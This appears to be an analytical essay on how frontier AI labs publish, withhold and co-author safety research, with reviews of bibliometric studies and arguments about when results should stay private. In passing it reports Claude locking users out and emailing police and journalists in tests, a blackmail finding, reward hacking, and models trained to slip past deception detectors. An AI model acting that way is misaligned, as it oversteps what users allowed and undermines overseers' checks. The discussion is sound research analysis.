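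In December 2025, OpenAI made publishing easier by opening an alignment blog for half-formed ideas, narrow results and subjects that change too quickly to suit a full paper. In the opening post, *Hello World*, the company compared the blog to a lab notebook and said it would share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". Bashkansky (2025), in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, recalled joining the alignment team that January and finding more safety research than expected. Much of it had no suitable outlet, because it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog and most of the company's researchers weren't on LessWrong.

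OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* drew criticism straight away, which is a large part of the reason to publish early. One reader objected that the opening post discussed developing AI capable of improving itself without saying that OpenAI would refrain if this couldn't be done safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have said so, and OpenAI added an earlier statement on the subject. The blog has since published a method for finding the most useful data for safety evaluations, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI clearly doesn't forbid all discussion of extreme risks, though a chief scientist can presumably get such work through review more easily than a new recruit can.

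In the discussion of Bashkansky's announcement, someone suggested that DeepMind start a similar site. A DeepMind researcher answered that the alignment team already posted its informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a separate website would mostly help the company's reputation. At least some informal sharing at DeepMind had therefore continued under the stricter rules.

### Anthropic's policy on safety research

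*On closed-door AI safety research* reports that in late 2023 a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff described a policy of publishing safety research even if it hurt the company commercially. However, Anthropic did not publish everything. It seemed to decide case by case, weighing a paper's benefits more heavily than the risk of misuse and commercial harm. That is somewhat weaker than a promise to ignore commercial harm. More recently, a lead researcher there said that people were "generally very free to publish things" but had to consider whether a result was useful enough to be worth writing up.

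Before joining Anthropic, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and came to believe that the company treats safety research as something to share but keeps its training methods and product design private. Carlini also admitted to having received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. The account dates from before Carlini had tried to publish anything there, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic promised a well-known recruit than of how it treats everyone else.

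Anthropic has published results that many companies would have preferred to hide. The document that accompanied its Claude 4 models described tests in which Claude could type commands into a computer, was told to take initiative, and discovered serious wrongdoing by its user. Claude often responded drastically, for example by locking the user out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic called these "concerning extremes". A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* recalled many news articles vilifying Claude after this and a related finding about blackmail, and thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Another reader thought Anthropic had seemed to present the behaviour as a feature. Either way, executives at a competitor could have concluded from the headlines that it was safer not to publish such tests.

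Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and frightening results from its own tests support that image. A policy of publishing safety research may therefore hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a company with a different reputation.

### How far to trust the accounts

Anonymous sources are enough to establish that review at DeepMind became stricter. The Financial Times had seven, who described a specific rule. DeepMind defended the changes, and Carlini had independently said something similar on the record. The many other articles add little because they mostly repeat the newspaper's findings. For instance, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* cites the same employees.

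The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Adler and Gao are named, but several of the most striking remarks come from anonymous former employees. Transformer and *On closed-door AI safety research* may also share a source, in which case two of the complaints come from the same person. The evidence about Anthropic comes mainly from people who were working there or about to start, who have reasons to be positive. Former employees are more likely to have grievances. If Anthropic had fewer disgruntled former staff in 2025, it would look more open than its competitors even if all three companies had the same rules.

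These accounts can't show how often companies block safety papers. Ten blocked papers would be alarming if researchers had submitted 12, but much less so if they had submitted 500, and only the companies know the totals. Authors also may not know the real reason a paper was blocked, and they tend to judge their own papers favorably. The evidence is therefore far too weak to support claims that a particular company suppresses most of its alignment research, or claims that the problem is trivial.

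### Hoarding, or lack of time?

Safety hoarding means keeping useful safety results private for commercial advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that frontier companies keep some safety research to themselves, but much less about why. It suggests that executives, lawyers and communications staff, rather than safety researchers, may have reasons to hoard.

One reason is that safer models are often better products. For example, a coding assistant might rig the tests its program is supposed to pass. This is called reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the job. A company that found a reliable fix could sell a better assistant until its competitors had the fix too. Methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check offer a similar advantage, because they also help developers train more capable models.

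A company might also keep its safety techniques secret so that, if governments pass stricter laws, it could comply before its competitors. Or it might wait to publish a safety breakthrough until the public cares more about AI risk, when it would do more for the company's reputation. Waiting would be risky because someone else might publish the same thing first.

Other reasons have more to do with embarrassment. If a company finds a technique that would make its models safer but is too expensive to use, publishing it invites people to ask why the company isn't using it.

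One reader, writing as a customer, doubted that companies could sell protection from catastrophe. If an AI system wiped out humanity, a business would suffer equally whether or not it had bought from the company responsible, so, as with pollution, it has little reason to pay its own supplier extra to reduce that risk. The customer would pay to avoid everyday failures. The reply was that everyday failures and catastrophic ones are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks wastes the customer's money, and it may also be an early sign of something much worse.

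If reliability helps sell AI products, companies should be most inclined to withhold results that make their current products more reliable, and should gain less from hiding work that matters only for future systems. This fits quite well with Gao's description of OpenAI, which he says publishes most of its research on extreme risks but keeps more of its practical work internal. But the pattern could also arise because much practical safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody would bother to write up.

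According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, mundane reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and people at frontier companies are busy releasing the next model. A team may want to apply a result internally before sharing it, or to check an alarming finding before it reaches the newspapers. There are also safety arguments for withholding some results, regardless of the commercial benefit.

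OpenAI's blog should help show whether safety work went unpublished mainly because researchers lacked time and a suitable place to publish, or because of hoarding. If time and venue were the main obstacles, an informal blog should bring out a lot of existing work, including work on making products reliable. If hoarding is the bigger problem, there will be many posts on subjects with no commercial value and few on things like reward hacking. Even that pattern wouldn't be conclusive, since OpenAI might have legitimate worries about releasing some of the missing work.

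### What self-driving car companies do with crash data

The evidence of hoarding is more direct among companies developing self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. Sharing these records could help every company prevent similar accidents, and tools for sharing them already exist. But companies rarely release more than the law requires, which is often only general information such as the month of the crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt.

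The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge. One called data "the new gold", because whoever solves a safety problem first can be first to market. Another complained about cars across the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over". The data is expensive to compile, and how a company labels and stores it can reveal how its AI models work. Sharing it was politically fraught even within a single company.

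These employees worked on safety and still regarded what they knew as a competitive asset, so the same could happen at frontier AI companies. But driverless car companies have a stronger incentive to keep safety knowledge to themselves. They can't put their cars on the road until they have shown that they are safe, whereas AI companies have been able to release chatbots without meeting a comparable requirement. Car buyers also worry about crashes more than most chatbot users worry about misaligned AI. Stricter AI laws would make the two industries more alike, and could give AI companies more reason to withhold safety research.

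Hoarding safety research means keeping quiet about a remedy, which is also different from keeping quiet about a danger, as General Motors did. GM knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags, but didn't recall the vehicles until about ten years later. It eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. The OpenAI staff who found it hard to publish problems without solutions were describing pressure to keep quiet about dangers. A company might exert that pressure even if its competitors could gain nothing from the paper.

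### Safety tests that stay inside companies

Companies also keep many of their safety tests private. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for measuring how often a model behaves badly. Four of the five worked in industry when they were interviewed, between November 2025 and January 2026. The interviewees worked on topics such as bias, toxic language and mental health, so their experience may not carry over to alignment research.

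Those in industry evaluated the safety of their own systems with user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), not with published benchmarks. One described these internal evaluations as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". Companies rarely share them or let outsiders examine them, so other researchers can't check most of the tests that inform companies' decisions.

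Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. They train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and a published test question soon ends up in the training data. One participant said that a question is valid only until you share it with someone, and gave each published dataset an estimated expiry date. User logs are private because they contain other people's conversations. A company can still explain in general terms how it tests its models, and Li and colleagues ask companies to do at least that.

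The study had only five participants, most of them from the researchers' own network or social media, so it can't show how common these practices are. But one participant's experience shows how secrecy can discourage people outside the companies. They had put a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but never found out whether any company was using it, so they abandoned plans to keep it up to date. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a similar problem for outside researchers choosing what to work on. They may spend months repeating work a company has already done, or skip an obvious project because they wrongly assume a company must be working on it.

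## What do publication and co-authorship counts show?

Several teams have counted AI companies' publications, citations and co-authorships, but most studied AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety makes up only about 2 per cent of that research, so even a complete change in how alignment researchers publish and collaborate would have little effect on the totals.

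### How much do the companies publish?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), came closest to measuring the companies' safety research directly. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five companies or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) from January 2020 to March 2025. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category much wider than alignment because it includes bias, privacy and factual errors.

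Many of the papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper and half of its citations. On that basis, the figures for all generative AI research were:

| | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
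| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| All five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| All six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the average company paper received about three and a half times as many citations. A few famous papers have a large effect on these averages. For example, the dataset is missing about 13,000 citations for OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, which used human feedback to train models to follow instructions. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters and the average for all five companies from 78 to 87. Microsoft, which published far more papers than OpenAI, had about as many citations per paper as the University of Washington.

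The companies were credited with 255 papers on safety and reliability and the universities with 438. The companies therefore had 37 per cent of the safety papers, compared with 30 per cent of all the generative AI papers. (One row in the published tables is labelled as all generative AI research but evidently leaves out the safety papers, because the totals only add up that way.) Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the universities, so other researchers use the work these companies release, even if the companies withhold some.

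Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggested that DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons and had shifted from pure research towards its Gemini product. This would fit what DeepMind's scientists told the Financial Times about its stricter rules. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where DeepMind's rules don't apply.

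The database that Strauss and colleagues used may be missing recent papers. It shows three leading universities writing fewer papers about language models in the second year after ChatGPT, which would be strange if true. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted AI papers on a preprint server, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and found that the number of purely academic papers grew by roughly half over the same year. Missing papers would make DeepMind's fall look bigger than it was, but they wouldn't explain why it was the steepest.

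### Did companies retreat from conferences?

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have published more papers each year and still ended up with a smaller share. On the preprint server, papers written entirely by company researchers rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, but made up about 6 per cent of the total in both years.

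A study of funding found a similar peak. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences for corporate funders. They found that companies funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. They suspect that the share fell because the pandemic and cost-cutting encouraged companies to turn to preprints and their own websites, which are faster and cheaper than conferences.

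The decline in funded papers began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the commercial rush that followed can't have started it. The rush might have made the decline worse, but the funding data stop too early to show whether it did.

The companies' papers became easier to check while their share of conference papers was falling. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven things another team would want when repeating an experiment, including the code, the data and a description of the hardware. Academic papers usually did better on these until 2017, and company papers usually did better from 2018. Over the whole period, company papers did better in 200 of 377 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance.

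Coakley and colleagues suggest an explanation for this apparent growth in openness: companies may now submit only papers that no longer give them a competitive edge, so they lose little by sharing the code. A company could therefore become more open about the papers it publishes while publishing less of its research.

### How much influence does company money have?

Industry-funded papers are cited more than other papers. For 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and Ruas found a median of 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. They also report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none.

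The medians are a better comparison than the percentages, which appear to come from the h-index. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding. Dividing each h-index by the number of papers gives 12 per cent and 4 per cent. On this measure, an industry-funded paper needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, compared with 893 for a paper with other funding.

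By one citation measure, industry-funded research was the least insular of three groups, although Gnewuch and Ruas describe it as increasingly insular. Industry-funded papers cited each other more than other papers cited them, by about 2 percentage points. The gap was larger for papers with public or charitable funding, and for papers with no funding.

None of this shows that company money makes research better or more influential. Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, and they release widely used software whose users cite the accompanying paper. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, so funding type accounts for very little of the variation in citations between papers.

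### Which safety subjects do companies publish on?

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) defined safety much more narrowly than Strauss and colleagues. They counted only research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. They searched for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had put on their websites, or whose first author worked at one of them. They found 80, or less than one paper per company per month.

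Of the 80 papers, 69 fell into four areas:

- improving how developers use human feedback in training (31)
- mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what is going on inside a model (19)
- making models behave reliably in unusual situations (10)
- testing models for dangerous abilities (9)

Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. The companies had published no qualifying papers on the safety of interactions between AI systems or on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

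Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design, for instance because someone has proved how they will behave. They expected this because they didn't foresee companies gaining much more from these areas. They may have been too pessimistic about model organisms. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, planned a model organism experiment in which he would give Claude a secret goal and then try to remove it.

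The largest area, human feedback, is also the one that most obviously improves products, which fits the suspicion that companies choose safety research with commercial benefits. But these are counts of what companies released, and some subjects are easier to release than others. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability relatively harmless to publish, while some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to succeed. They also left out anything a company shared in a form other than a paper. An earlier version of their study missed some relevant papers because of faulty code, and in a sample of 80, a few omissions can change the percentages noticeably.

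Strauss and colleagues, whose data run to March 2025, found that companies concentrated on alignment and testing and left most research on bias to universities. They also searched for work on particular risks and settings, such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance, and found it in 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers. Because the share was low at universities too, a lack of commercial interest can't fully explain why so few papers covered these subjects.

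### How often do companies and universities write papers together?

Strauss and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities they studied, but they gave no number. Their other figures suggest that company researchers did write with outsiders. The companies appeared on 383 safety papers but received credit for only 255, so about a third of the authorship apparently belonged to people elsewhere, though some of them may have been company employees whose affiliation the database failed to record.

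Studies of AI in general find that companies and academics write many papers together. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that around 25 per cent of papers in its "AI" category involve industry collaboration, and that this share has been rising in most of the subfields it covers. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied two conferences from 2010 to 2023 and found that academics led most of the joint work. According to Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, company authors appear mostly in mixed teams, whose papers and software do better than those of other teams. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, found that the most-cited papers were those with authors from both large technology companies and universities.

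Maganur and Kejriwal classified 2,528 of 12,520 papers in 2021 as joint work between academia and industry, and 7,441 of 44,832 in 2025, an apparent drop from 20 per cent to 17 per cent. But they couldn't tell where the authors worked for about a third of the papers in each year. They checked 50 of these from each year by hand, and about 20 per cent of the 2021 sample and 30 per cent of the 2025 sample were joint papers. Applying those proportions to all the unclassified papers gives an overall joint share of about 27 per cent in 2021 and 28 per cent in 2025. With samples of only 50, the true figure for 2025 could be several points higher or lower, so there is no clear trend.

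Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless call this collaboration "suppressed", because there is much less of it than random mixing would produce. Suppose that four-fifths of authors are academics, the rest work in industry, and each paper has five authors drawn at random. About 33 per cent of papers (0.8⁵) would have only academic authors and almost none would have only industry authors, so about 67 per cent would be joint. Maganur and Kejriwal did this calculation with the real proportions and team sizes, then divided the actual share of joint papers by the expected share. The ratio was well below one in every large subfield they examined.

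A ratio below one isn't very surprising, because people mostly write papers with colleagues in the same building. A similar calculation for two neighbouring universities would probably also give a figure below one. The ratio would be evidence that something was suppressing collaboration only if it fell over time or was lower than in comparable fields.

We also learn little about alignment from these studies. If safety makes up 2 per cent of AI research and about a quarter of safety papers are joint, every joint safety paper could disappear and the joint share of all AI papers would drop by only half a percentage point. The industry partners are often not frontier companies either. Alibaba had the most collaborations in the "AI" category of *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, and IBM, Huawei and Tencent were also major partners. None of these studies counts papers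 co-written by researchers at rival companies, which would be the most direct evidence of whether competition has divided them.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, but they studied a different division. They compared safety researchers, who worry about controlling capable AI systems, with ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination.

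Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant results. That left 6,442 papers. They classified a paper as pure safety if it contained only safety terms, pure ethics if it contained only ethics terms, and mixed if it contained both. They labeled each author based on all of that person's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had written one together.

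Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. It was 83.1 per cent, which they describe as over four in five collaborations staying within safety or within ethics.

If everyone chose co-authors at random, about 51 per cent of links would still fall within a group. The network included 1,233 safety-only authors and 1,003 ethics-only authors, or 2,236 altogether. If both ends of a link are picked at random from these people, the chance that both are safety authors is (1,233 ÷ 2,236)², or 30.4 per cent, and the chance that both are ethics authors is (1,003 ÷ 2,236)², or 20.1 per cent.

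The 51 per cent baseline is the right comparison only if the 83.1 per cent leaves out links to the other 2,328 authors, who had mixed labels and made up just over half of the network. If it included them, random links would join two safety-only or two ethics-only authors only 12 per cent of the time. The published figures show that it leaves them out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links were to other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links were to other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the groups, this implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, were within a group. The baseline therefore applies, and the two groups do seem to collaborate much less than they would at random.

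The labels are puzzling, however. If safety-only authors have written only pure safety papers, and ethics-only authors only pure ethics papers, no one in one group can have written a paper with anyone in the other, so homophily would have to be 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller may have sorted authors more loosely for this calculation, perhaps by which kind of term was more common in their papers. This wouldn't change the baseline much, since even a 60:40 split between the groups gives 52 per cent, but it leaves some doubt about who belongs to each group.

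A more serious problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, they gain a link and both become more likely to count as safety authors. For someone with only two papers, that paper is half the evidence for their label. Homophily would therefore be well above 51 per cent even if people had no preference for their own community. Roytburg and Miller found a significant difference between their result and networks with shuffled labels, but shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers, so it doesn't solve this problem. It would be fairer to label each pair of authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

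### Do a few people hold the two groups together?

Roytburg and Miller also examined how co-authorship connects safety and ethics researchers. Two researchers who have never worked together may be linked by a shared co-author or a longer chain of co-authors. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors, and the top 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent.

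Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the groups depends on a few brokers. But most of this concentration exists because a few people have very many co-authors, and it would appear however the network was divided in two. When the group labels were shuffled, the top 1 per cent were still on 52.9 per cent of the chains and the top 5 per cent on 86.4 per cent.

To test how fragile the connections were, Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors and measured the network again. Homophily rose from 83.1 per cent to 85.8 per cent without the top 100 authors, 89.7 per cent without the top 200 and 90.7 per cent without the top 400, so these authors evidently help to connect the groups. They also stress that removing the top 100 cut the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent to zero, but the same thing happened in the shuffled networks, so the drop isn't specific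 to safety and ethics.

Their figures for longer chains of co-authors show a less stark divide. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels. Such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so part of the apparent distance between the communities may come from how scattered ethics research is.

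### Why this isn't evidence about the companies

Even if the 83.1 per cent figure is correct, it doesn't show that companies separated alignment researchers from one another, because Roytburg and Miller sorted people by subject and did not measure where they worked. If safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had been writing papers together and then stopped, the lost links would all have been between safety authors. Homophily would therefore fall, and the field would look slightly more integrated by this measure.

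The study can't show a change over time either. Its homophily figure combines papers from 2020 to 2025, all published after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Safety and ethics research also grew out of different intellectual traditions, so some gap between them would probably exist even without AI companies.

Companies could still have widened that gap. Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish a lot on alignment and little on bias, which may give people who want to study bias less reason to work there and fewer chances to write with the safety teams. This would reduce collaboration between alignment and bias researchers, but not necessarily among alignment researchers.

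### What the counts miss

All of these studies miss work that companies never published, and most also miss a good deal of public work. Many rely at least partly on OpenAlex, a free database of research papers. Strauss and colleagues report that it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect those from the company's website. A study that relied on OpenAlex alone would have left out one of the largest employers of alignment researchers.

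The lack of forum posts is an even bigger gap in these counts. In a 2022 survey, about half of respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research. Roytburg and Miller included only conference papers, and Delaney and colleagues included only papers. Neither count would include OpenAI's alignment blog or the informal posts by DeepMind's alignment team. A researcher who stopped publishing at conferences and started posting rough results every month would seem to be sharing less, although others would be learning more from them, and sooner.

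Co-authorship is also an imperfect sign of cooperation. Friends at rival companies may discuss their work every week without writing a paper together, and two people on a paper with 40 authors may never have spoken. If someone leaves Berkeley for Anthropic and finishes a paper with their old colleagues, the paper counts as collaboration between a company and a university, even if the two institutions don't otherwise work together.

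*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) comes closest to a study of alignment researchers alone. It analysed Alignment Forum posts and papers, and found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. It also observed that newcomers found the field hard to enter because researchers shared ideas across different media for speed. The study came out before ChatGPT, when secrecy at the companies was less of an issue. It examined what people were writing, and nobody seems to have published a map of co-authorship in alignment.

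Someone could list alignment papers and posts going back to about 2015, with each author's employer at the time, and count how many co-authorship links crossed between employers each year. They would also have to allow for the way the field has grown. If researchers are spread evenly over ten organisations and choose partners at random, 90 per cent of links will cross between organisations. With four organisations, 75 per cent will. A company with three alignment researchers also has to look outside for help, whereas one with 40 can usually find it internally. Joint papers between companies could therefore become rarer without any company forbidding them or anyone becoming less willing to cooperate.

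## When should an alignment result be kept private?

Some alignment results could do harm if everybody had them, so a company may withhold one for safety rather than for its own advantage. Researchers were arguing about which results might be harmful well before ChatGPT, and MIRI decided early on to keep its work internal.

### Capability spillover

Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else. The condition matters because he was much more worried about openness on algorithms and code, which would make the race between developers closer. Suppose a developer needs six months to design and test controls once its AI otherwise works. It can wait that long and stay ahead if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead, a competitor would overtake it.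 The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the controls. A safety paper that also shows how to make models more capable shortens the lead.

A lead only helps if the developer in front uses it to be careful. Bostrom also thought developers would have less reason to cut corners if they expected to share in the benefits whoever won, and that a habit of openness might build the goodwill for such sharing. He assumed safety work would be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness would mostly speed up other AI research. That assumption looks weaker now that companies review and sometimes block safety papers, and safety research has more to gain from openness than it did in 2017.

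Spillover from interpretability research into capabilities is hard to judge. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, described several ways it could happen. Understanding a network better might directly suggest a better design, or inspire someone else to look for one. It might also let capabilities researchers work faster, because they could see sooner whether a model had learned what they wanted. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers that cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a core motivation, and the people who wrote them confirmed this.

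Chan later argued, in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that no interpretability finding had produced a real capability advance that lasted in the best models. Chan didn't find this very reassuring, because so few proposed improvements of any kind last that a handful of failures tells us little, and a single success could matter a great deal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the field more credit, citing "numerous fundamental improvements" that came from studying attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. Much of that study was informal, though, and some people wouldn't call it interpretability.

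Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that as interpretability becomes more useful for safety, it also becomes more useful for capabilities, since both uses depend on understanding the model. If they are right, past papers may have been harmless only because the methods weren't yet good enough to be useful for anything. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that publishing is irreversible and that five harmless papers don't show that the sixth will be harmless.

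One commenter replied that researchers should hold back a result only when they have a specific reason, such as a physicist's suspicion that a finding could lead to a bomb. Merely having learned something about neural networks would not be enough. This rule is easier to follow, and under it researchers would have published nearly all the interpretability research of the time. But it doesn't protect against the case that worried MIRI, where nobody can tell for years what an insight will be good for. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

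### Telling people what models can do

The results of capability tests can also speed up AI, by attracting investors and showing developers what to fix. In 2023, the team that later became METR had to decide how much to publish about language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. At the team's request, Christiano (2023) wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano's estimate, described as a wild guess, was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

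The main benefit of publishing tests of a model's abilities was avoiding harmful surprises. A developer that underestimates its model will take too few precautions, and governments tend to respond to abilities they can see. Developers already have a good idea of what their models can do, so published tests mainly inform everyone else.

Christiano also thought that speeding up AI did less harm than people feared, because making an improvement today leaves one fewer to make later. Christiano roughly estimated that speeding up progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later. A later day would be worth about twice as much as a day now, because safety researchers would have more realistic systems to study, so the half day regained would offset the day lost. If nine-tenths of a day were regained, the speedup would do more good than harm (a gain of 1.8 for a loss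 of 1), but if only a tenth were regained, it would do more harm than good (0.2 for 1). Christiano was open to any fraction from zero to nine-tenths, and nobody has measured it.

Christiano was optimistic partly because he expected agents to work through steps that people could read and check. A critic in the comments expected developers to train agents on whole tasks with reinforcement learning instead, which would make the agents harder to follow. The critic still agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good on balance, so the case for sharing doesn't depend on who was right about agents.

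### Misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that could be used for harm helps attackers more than defenders. They noticed that people arguing about GPT-2 had borrowed many ideas from computer security. In that field, publishing a flaw after a short delay works well because a fix often takes only weeks to write, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it.

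Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. Habits can be even harder to fix. Criminals have used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which a software update can't change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the other benefits of open science, so they didn't conclude that researchers should withhold the work in every such case.

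Many weaknesses that alignment researchers find seem fixable, much like software flaws. If someone finds a weakness in a common training method, the few frontier companies can retrain their own systems. Open-weight models are harder to fix because people keep the copies they have already downloaded. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that researchers should not release the details of successful attacks on the safeguards of powerful models that are already public. That seems right for a working method that anyone could copy. A general description of the weakness is less dangerous and may be enough to get other companies to look for it.

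Researchers can also publish only part of a result. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication most helps people who can use it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who those people are depends on what the researchers release. An expert team may need only the central idea, while less skilled people need the code, and people who can't afford the computing power need the trained model. Leaving out the code therefore hinders amateurs more than governments, but it also hinders defenders who lack skill or money.

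### Contaminating the training data

AI companies' training data includes papers about how AI systems misbehave. A model trained on many claims that AIs deceive people may be more likely to deceive people. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" and suggested that developers filter such material out of the training data. Unlike secrecy, filtering lets human researchers read the papers. Hobbhahn and Chan doubted that any filter would catch everything. But fiction about treacherous machines long predates alignment research, so keeping one more paper private would probably do little to prevent self-fulfilling misalignment.

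The case for keeping some tests private is stronger. If researchers publish a way of detecting deception, a developer may train its model until the detector stops going off, and end up with a model that deceives people in ways the detector misses. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted the field to hold some tests in reserve. This is a reason to withhold those particular tests, but not their results.

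### What outsiders add

Publishing lets other people find mistakes. Bostrom thought safety research needed this more than capabilities research did, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works. Developers constantly see how capable their system is, but they may not see a dangerous flaw until it is too late. An outsider with no stake in the project is less likely to share the team's optimism.

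*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes a recent case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them because they had used inconsistent methods. If two companies had done the original studies and kept them private, each would probably have continued to believe its own partly correct conclusion.

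A company that wants corrections without publicity could show its work to a few trusted outsiders. This preserves some of the benefit of publishing and most of the secrecy, but the people a company trusts tend to already share its views. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that these private circles usually leave out newcomers, who also need publications of their own to show employers what they can do.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for openness, based on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It argues that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets many groups work on safety in their own ways. One example is Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google DeepMind released for looking inside its open-weight Gemma models. But the paper mainly discusses open models and software, and a company could release all its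 safety tools while keeping its most awkward findings private.

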